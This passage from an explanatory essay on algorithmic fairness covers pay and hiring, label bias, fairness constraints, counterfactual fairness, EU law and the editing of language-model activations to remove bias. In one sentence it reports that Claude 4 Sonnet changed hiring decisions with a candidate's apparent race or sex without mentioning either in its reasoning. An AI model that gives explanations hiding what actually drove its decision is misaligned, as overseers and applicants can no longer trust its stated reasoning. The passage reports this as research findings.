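Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the second firm has a moral reason not to do this. For Hellman, an action compounds an injustice if it makes the harm worse and the person acting takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for the action. Hellman's main example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The higher price may be actuarially correct, since abused women are more likely to die. But by using the abuse to set the price, the insurer adds financial harm to the physical harm she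 has already suffered.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts against an action, and accepts that other reasons can outweigh it. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner was once a victim of abuse. An insurer that charged abused women the normal price might lose customers to competitors that charged those women more, which is a reason for a law that covers all insurers. The person acting also need not be certain about the cause. If unequal treatment probably explains part of a woman's low salary, the second firm has some reason to disregard that salary, and the more probable the explanation, the stronger the reason.

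Better data does not remove the problem, because the data were already accurate, and different data may not help either. Hellman imagines a lender who stops using income because racial discrimination has lowered some applicants' pay, and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may have damaged all three of these too. Hellman accepts that machine learning could find predictors that past injustice has affected less, but only if developers look for them.

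Eidelson objects that Hellman's principle covers too much. Suppose a parole board uses a personality test to predict violence, and one prisoner scores badly because of abuse in childhood. The board would care about a violent personality even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson therefore thinks the board does not draw on the abuse, and owes this prisoner what it owes anyone equally dangerous and equally unlucky. Similarly, the second firm might use previous salaries even if no employer had ever discriminated. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* adds that Hellman's principle gets some of its appeal illegitimately from a different duty, and that algorithms rarely violate some versions of the principle.

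The objection is fairly strong against Hellman's view of the second firm, but it is no defence of a chatbot that suggests $90,000 because the user is a woman. If employers had always paid men and women alike, her sex would not help predict pay in this job. The lower figure is a useful prediction only because employers have underpaid women, so the chatbot's advice does draw on that underpayment. Eidelson grants that using an unjust pattern in this way can be wrong, because it can express acceptance of the pattern.

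Eidelson gives another explanation of what is wrong in cases like the second firm. Inequality that follows lines such as race or sex does harm that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. Employers start to use the visible trait as a shortcut, people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Even perfectly accurate selection can keep such a pattern going. This argument is about future effects, so it does not require anyone to find out why a particular woman earns less. But it fails wherever a remedy would make the pattern worse, as when a bank relaxes its lending rules and many of the new borrowers lose their homes.

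The two accounts protect different people. If a former employer cheated a man out of part of his salary, Hellman's principle gives the second firm a reason to disregard his low pay. Eidelson's argument gives it none, because helping him would not change any pattern between groups. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many more women than men, but women's shorter height is not the result of a wrong, so Eidelson's argument can be used against the rule and Hellman's principle cannot.

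## Changing the target, the model or the pay itself

Suppose the invented company accepts that men and women who do the same job equally well should earn the same. It can apply that standard to what its model predicts, the facts it gives the model, the way it chooses between possible models during training, or the pay itself.

### Changing what the model predicts or sees

The simplest remedy is to use a better label where one exists. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients the health algorithm selected. But an employer whose only record of quality is its managers' opinions may have nothing better to predict.

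Isley and colleagues studied this situation using the master's program applications they had rescored in men's favour. They trained their models on the altered scores and changed only the information the models received. One method, redaction, removed names, pronouns and other signs of an applicant's sex. A second program could still tell men's redacted applications from women's with a score of 81 percent, compared with 99.6 for the full text, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. A redacted model passes any audit study that changes only the deleted cues, because those cues are removed from its input, but it can still penalise women based on the rest of the text.

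Another method scored each application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and took the average. This also guarantees a perfect audit result. But the model's slight preference for women under the original scores had probably stood in for qualifications it measured poorly, so removing it penalised well-qualified women.

The best results came from a list of 396 criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience, that the researchers drew up with the admissions staff. A language model rated every application on each criterion, and the prediction model used only those ratings. It selected the most balanced class, and the best one as judged by the original scores, no matter how strongly the altered scores favoured men. This approach assumes that only relevant qualifications should count.

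A biased label can still distort how much each qualification counts. If women do more public service, a model trained on scores biased against women may give public service too little weight. The researchers also simulated favouritism towards applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The model still passed the audit, but the quality of the class fell as the favouritism grew. Somebody also has to decide which qualifications to list, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward.

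### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

A fairness constraint leaves the data alone and restricts the model. The designers choose a statistic that must be the same for each group, and the training program looks for the most accurate model that satisfies it. The simplest constraint is equal selection rates, also called demographic parity:

P(selected | women) = P(selected | men)

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require two equations:

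P(selected | qualified women) = P(selected | qualified men)

P(selected | unqualified women) = P(selected | unqualified men)

Requiring only the first of these two equations is called equal opportunity. Equal selection rates remove a gap in outputs, while equalized odds removes a gap in error rates. But a training program can use only somebody's record of who is qualified, which may be wrong.

Suppose the invented company considers 100 men and 100 women for promotion, and 50 of each are qualified. Its managers record all 50 qualified men as qualified, but only 30 of the qualified women. The table compares three models, each of which selects only qualified people.

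| Model selects | Correct, by the managers' records | Correct, by real qualifications | Qualified women missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men and 30 women, as the managers would | 100% | 90% | 20 |
| 50 men and 50 women | 90% | 100% | 0 |
| 30 men and 30 women | 90% | 80% | 20 |

The first model satisfies equalized odds because it matches the managers' records for everyone, which also means it reproduces all of their bias. The second model is fair, but it promotes 20 of the 70 women recorded as unqualified and none of the men recorded as unqualified, so a check for equal error rates against those records would reject it.

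Requiring equal selection rates rules out the first model but does not distinguish between the other two. The third model achieves equality by passing over 20 qualified men, which helps no woman, and it looks exactly as accurate as the second when judged against the managers' records. The constraint also assumes that the groups are equally qualified, or that the company should treat them as if they were. If the women were better qualified than the men, equal selection rates would put them at a disadvantage.

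### When a constraint recovers the best model

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under some conditions, an equal opportunity constraint can undo bias in the data without anyone correcting the labels.

Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and half of each group would do well. The best possible rule based on their applications accepts half of each group and judges 80 percent of each group correctly. The records are accurate for men, but a prejudiced manager has marked a random half of the women who would do well as failures.

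| Rule | Mistakes, by the records | Mistakes, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| The best rule | 95 | 80 |
| The best rule for men, but reject every woman | 85 | 110 |
| Reject everyone | 175 | 200 |

A program that only minimises recorded mistakes will reject every woman. The records now show 30 failures and 20 successes among the 50 women the best rule accepts, so rejecting them all looks more accurate.

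Equal opportunity forbids a program from rejecting every woman unless it also rejects every man. The best rule accepts 120 of the 150 men and 20 of the 25 women recorded as successes, which is 80 percent in each case. The manager's false entries fell at random and left the proportion of women accepted at 80 percent, so the best rule passes the test even on the biased records. A program that rejected everyone would also pass, but with three times as many men as women, it would make far more mistakes than the best rule.

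In the general theorem, r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and η is how often the best rule is wrong. A fraction ν of that group's good labels have been turned into bad ones. If no records are missing, the constraint recovers the best rule whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × ((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

and a second, similar inequality holds. The full version also allows for missing records. If the disadvantaged group makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the constraint works for any amount of bias short of total. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule is more reliable for some people than for others.

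The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal shares of qualified people in both groups, and a best rule that is equally reliable for both. It also assumes that the advantaged group's records are accurate and that the false labels fall at random among the qualified members of the other group. This last assumption fails if the managers mainly underrate mothers. The choice of constraint also matters, because equalized odds fails when labels are biased. Accepting a qualified woman who was wrongly marked as unqualified counts as an error, and the model does not make this error with men.

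*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) used simulations to test a related result, Blum and Stangl's proof that equalized odds works when qualified members of the minority are missing from the data. With 300 training examples, the model constrained to satisfy equalized odds agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of new cases. Reaching 98 percent took 30,000 examples, even though the model had only seven adjustable numbers. When half of the minority but 80 percent of the majority were qualified, agreement for the minority fell to 42 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

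More data therefore helps here, but only with a constraint. The constraint works because the designers assume that the groups are equally qualified, which the records appear to contradict. A company can use the theorem if it has good reason to believe that assumption, but it cannot learn from the theorem whether its groups differ.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

A common objection to fairness constraints is that they make models less accurate. A constraint cannot improve the best achievable score on the training data, because it only rules out some models. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) sets out when a loss of accuracy is unavoidable in theory. If the most accurate model's errors differ between two groups, and its predictions for the worse-off group cannot be improved, the only way to equalise the errors is to make worse predictions for the other group.

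When the labels are biased, however, the score is misleading. In the hiring example, the constraint appears to add ten mistakes but actually prevents 30. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an earlier study by Wick and colleagues that found the same pattern in simulations, where fairness and accuracy rose together when measured with fair labels.

Real data that include both biased and better labels are rare. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 students that included both their actual school results and other people's guesses of those results. They trained models on the guesses and applied various fairness methods. These methods reduced accuracy when it was measured against the guesses but increased it when it was measured against the actual results. *ProbLog4Fairness* reports a similar problem with exam data labelled by people whom researchers had primed to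 be biased against boys. Scoring competing methods on the biased labels made them seem better than they were.

The same mistake can mislead a developer who is trying to be fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies programs that outline objects in pictures, warns that closing a gap measured against corrupted labels may increase the real bias. On a collection of celebrity portraits, three common remedies did little or nothing to reduce the real gap.

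Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and argue that accuracy and fairness usually support each other. They consider models whose predictions are right on average for the whole population. For yes-or-no outcomes, they prove that two kinds of unfairness, predictions that are too high or low for a group and unequal errors between groups, add up (with suitable weights) to a fixed budget:

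budget = average squared error × difference in group make-up

The last term is the difference between, for example, women's share of the people with a good outcome and their share of those with a bad one. A more accurate model has a smaller budget, so there is less unfairness to divide between these kinds. In experiments, many fairness methods mostly reduced one kind while increasing the other.

This is a good argument for accuracy when the labels are sound, but it is falsely reassuring when they are biased. The promotion model that copied the managers made no errors when judged against their records, so its budget was zero, yet it rejected 20 qualified women.

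Measuring accuracy against biased labels therefore overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer, though there may still be some loss. With the students, researchers could check the guesses against real results. They can't do this with pay, because nobody records what a salary should have been. A company that calls equal pay recommendations more accurate can only mean that they are closer to a standard it has already adopted.

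### If she had been a man

Error rates compare groups. Counterfactual fairness instead asks about one person, and requires that the prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group. For a woman with features x, the condition is

P(prediction if she were a man | x, woman) = P(prediction if she were a woman | x, woman)

A counterfactual test is more demanding than an audit study, because if a woman had been born male, other facts about her might have been different too. The test therefore needs a causal model of what sex affects and how.

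The invented company's model without the column for sex shows the difference. An audit that changes only the employee's sex finds no change in the prediction, because sex is not an input. But the model predicts $5,490 less for anyone who has taken a career break, and 60 percent of the women have taken one, compared with 10 percent of the men. Suppose that sex causes this gap, and that every woman who would have taken a break as a man also took one as a woman. Then 50 of every 60 women with a break would not have taken one as men. The model fails the test because it would have predicted $5,490 more for those 50 if they had been men.

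Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, apply this idea to the data. They imagine a world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or indirectly, and estimate each person's record in that world. Groups there have the same rate of good outcomes, so several fairness constraints that normally conflict hold at the same time. In simulations and on American mortgage data, models trained on the adjusted records satisfied the fairness criteria without losing predictive performance.

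The trade-off disappears because the adjustment removes the difference that caused it, which makes its absence less impressive. A model that performs well on the adjusted records is predicting the imagined world well. In a simulation, researchers know what that world looks like, but for real mortgages the result depends on whether their causal model is right.

Even people who agree on the causal model can disagree about which effects of sex are acceptable. Suppose that sex explains the whole difference in hours between the man who earns $1,800 for a 45-hour week and the woman who earns $1,440 for 36 hours at the same rate. Someone who considers this effect on pay unfair would change her record to $1,800, while someone who considers the difference in hours a choice that an employer may respect would leave it at $1,440.

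Leininger and colleagues mostly work with the strict version, in which no path is acceptable, but they mention a variant that permits chosen paths. The variant is more plausible for pay, because few people think a company should pay for hours that nobody worked. But its result depends on which paths are treated as acceptable, and the causal model can't settle that. The model can still make the disagreement precise, so that two people arguing about "the adjusted pay gap" can see that they are arguing about the path through hours worked.

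### Instructions, post-training and edits to language models

A company that uses somebody else's chatbot usually can't change its training data or labels. The easiest remedy left is to tell the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies found that this worked well when models judged simple applications.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions against bias still worked under conditions closer to real hiring. They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race and sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four such instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles. In the simple version of the test, interview rates differed little between groups, with gaps close to zero.

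The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With the same instructions still in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Gender gaps were generally smaller.

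The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's description of itself, which suggests that those phrases did not cause them. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, without mentioning either in its reasoning.

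These gaps run in the opposite direction to those in salary estimates. Keita and colleagues found that the estimates favoured men even when the model played an expert with fairness training. A remedy that simply pushed a model's answers towards women would therefore make its interview decisions worse. Both cases need a remedy that stops sex and race from affecting the answer.

Karvonen and Marks tried to achieve this by editing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about men and for text about women, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents sex. They did the same for race. Whenever the model later processed an application, their program replaced each activation v with

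v − (v·u − b) × u

where u is the direction, v·u is how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If men's activations lie at 3 on average and women's at 1, the edit moves every activation to 2 and leaves everything else about it unchanged.

This worked much better than instructions. In the four models whose internal calculations the researchers could edit, the gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also helped when the only sign of a candidate's likely race was their college, such as Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Georgetown. The researchers had found the directions using invented examples, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test modestly, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) had roughly halved racial bias in two small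 models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

Only someone with access to a model's internal calculations can make such an edit, which excludes most customers of commercial chatbots. The tests covered two racial groups and two sexes, mostly lacked job descriptions, and did not include salaries. For salaries, someone would also have to decide the level at which to equalise pay. If a model suggests $100,000 to men and $90,000 to women, treating everyone as halfway between the two might well produce suggestions of about $95,000 for everyone, which is less than the men were offered before.

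*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) gives an older reason for caution about removing sex from a model's representations. It examined two methods meant to remove gender bias from word embeddings and found that they left most of the bias in place, even though it had almost disappeared by the usual measure. Words that had been stereotypically female, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", still lay close to one another. When the researchers had a program sort the most biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the original male and female stereotypes for 92.5 percent of the words with one method and 85.6 percent with the other.

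More recent evidence supports this. Isley and colleagues adjusted the numbers that represented each application until none of them correlated with the applicant's sex. The model still showed moderate bias in the audit test, and it selected a weaker class than the model based on the list of criteria. The evidence for Karvonen and Marks's edit is stronger, because they measured the decisions themselves. Even so, a gap of 1 point in the situations they tested does not guarantee a small gap in others, as the failure of the instructions showed.

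Developers can also build the standard into a model during post-training. This reaches every customer, but what the model learns depends on the developer's examples. Those examples may have removed the gap in interview decisions but not the one in salary advice. Karvonen and Marks think further targeted training might eventually remove some of the gaps they found, but the models they tested had presumably already had such training.

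### What a law on data quality can reach

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include software that selects job applicants or decides on promotion or the terms of employment. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, look for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps against any they find. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct these biases.

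These duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Non-discrimination law and data protection law, which Zuiderveen Borgesius named as the main legal tools against discrimination by AI, already apply.

The invented company's payroll would do well on most of Article 10's requirements. It covers everyone, every figure is correct, and men and women appear in equal numbers. The requirements that could expose the $10,000 gap are the duties to look for biases and to state what the data measure. A developer who has to write down "we assume that past salaries measure what the work is worth" may notice that this is false. But Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law does not define at all how developers should detect and correct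 bias in practice.

Their experiments suggest that representativeness, the easiest requirement to check, is often the least important. They trained models on eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute, first removing members of the disadvantaged group and then falsifying their labels. For sex in the Adult census data, the share of high earners the model initially identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women.

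| Change to the training data | Gap in high earners found |
|---|---|
| None | 8 points |
| 80 percent of the women removed | 9 points |
| All the women removed | 21 points |
| 20 percent of high-earning women labelled as low earners | 21 points |
| All high-earning women labelled as low earners | 55 points |

Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving women out. Once a fifth of the labels were false, including the disadvantaged group did not help it in six of the eight combinations. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that hastily adding such groups can do more harm than good, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Their result also depends on the two groups being similar enough for one model to serve both, which was not true of the faces in *Gender Shades*.

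A chatbot that tells an applicant what salary to request probably falls outside the law's high-risk category, because it doesn't select applicants or decide anyone's pay. Even if an employer finds the $10,000 gap and corrects its model, Article 10 does not require it to raise any woman's pay.

### Changing the pay

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive deals with the salaries themselves. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law. Employers must tell applicants the starting salary or its range, and may not ask what they earned before, which rules out the second firm's practice of matching previous salaries. Employees can ask for the average pay of men and women who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers with at least 100 workers must report their pay gaps, with the first reports due in June 2027, though the smaller of these firms have longer.

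An employer must assess its pay together with workers' representatives if a report shows a gap of at least 5 percent in any category of workers and the employer can neither justify the gap on neutral grounds nor correct it within six months. In the invented company, women earn 10 percent less than men for the same job done equally well, so the gap would have no justification. Raising the 1,000 women's salaries to match the men's would cost $10 million a year. An ordinary model trained on the new payroll would then predict $100,000 for everyone, without a constraint, an edit or a causal model.

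It is too early to know what the directive will achieve, but some countries introduced similar rules much earlier. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) examines a 2006 Danish law that made firms above a certain size produce pay statistics for men and women. In the firms covered by the law, the pay gap narrowed by about 2 percentage points, or 13 percent of its earlier size, compared with similar firms that were not covered, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. Productivity also fell, but profits did not.

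A 2011 Austrian law required firms to report pay by sex to their own employees. In *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?*, Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha (2023) found that it had no clear effect on the wages of either men or women. The EU directive is stronger because it obliges employers to act on a large unexplained gap, not just report it. That is a reason to expect more from the directive, but it isn't evidence that it will work.

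Pay transparency can also lower wages overall. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023) examined American state laws that protect employees' right to discuss their salaries, and found that wages fell by about 2 percent. They argue that employers refuse raises more firmly because they expect colleagues to hear about any raise and ask for the same. A woman at such a firm may earn the same as the man beside her because he has lost a raise.

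Telling applicants the salary range could also backfire, as it apparently did on Hired.com. Employers can avoid this by giving a single starting salary, which the directive allows, but they may prefer a range because it leaves them room to negotiate.

The directive compares people whose work is the same or of equal value, so somebody still has to decide how many points a nurse's night shifts are worth against an electrician's risk of injury. If the company undervalues the nurses' work, it can report no pay gap within any category and still underpay them.
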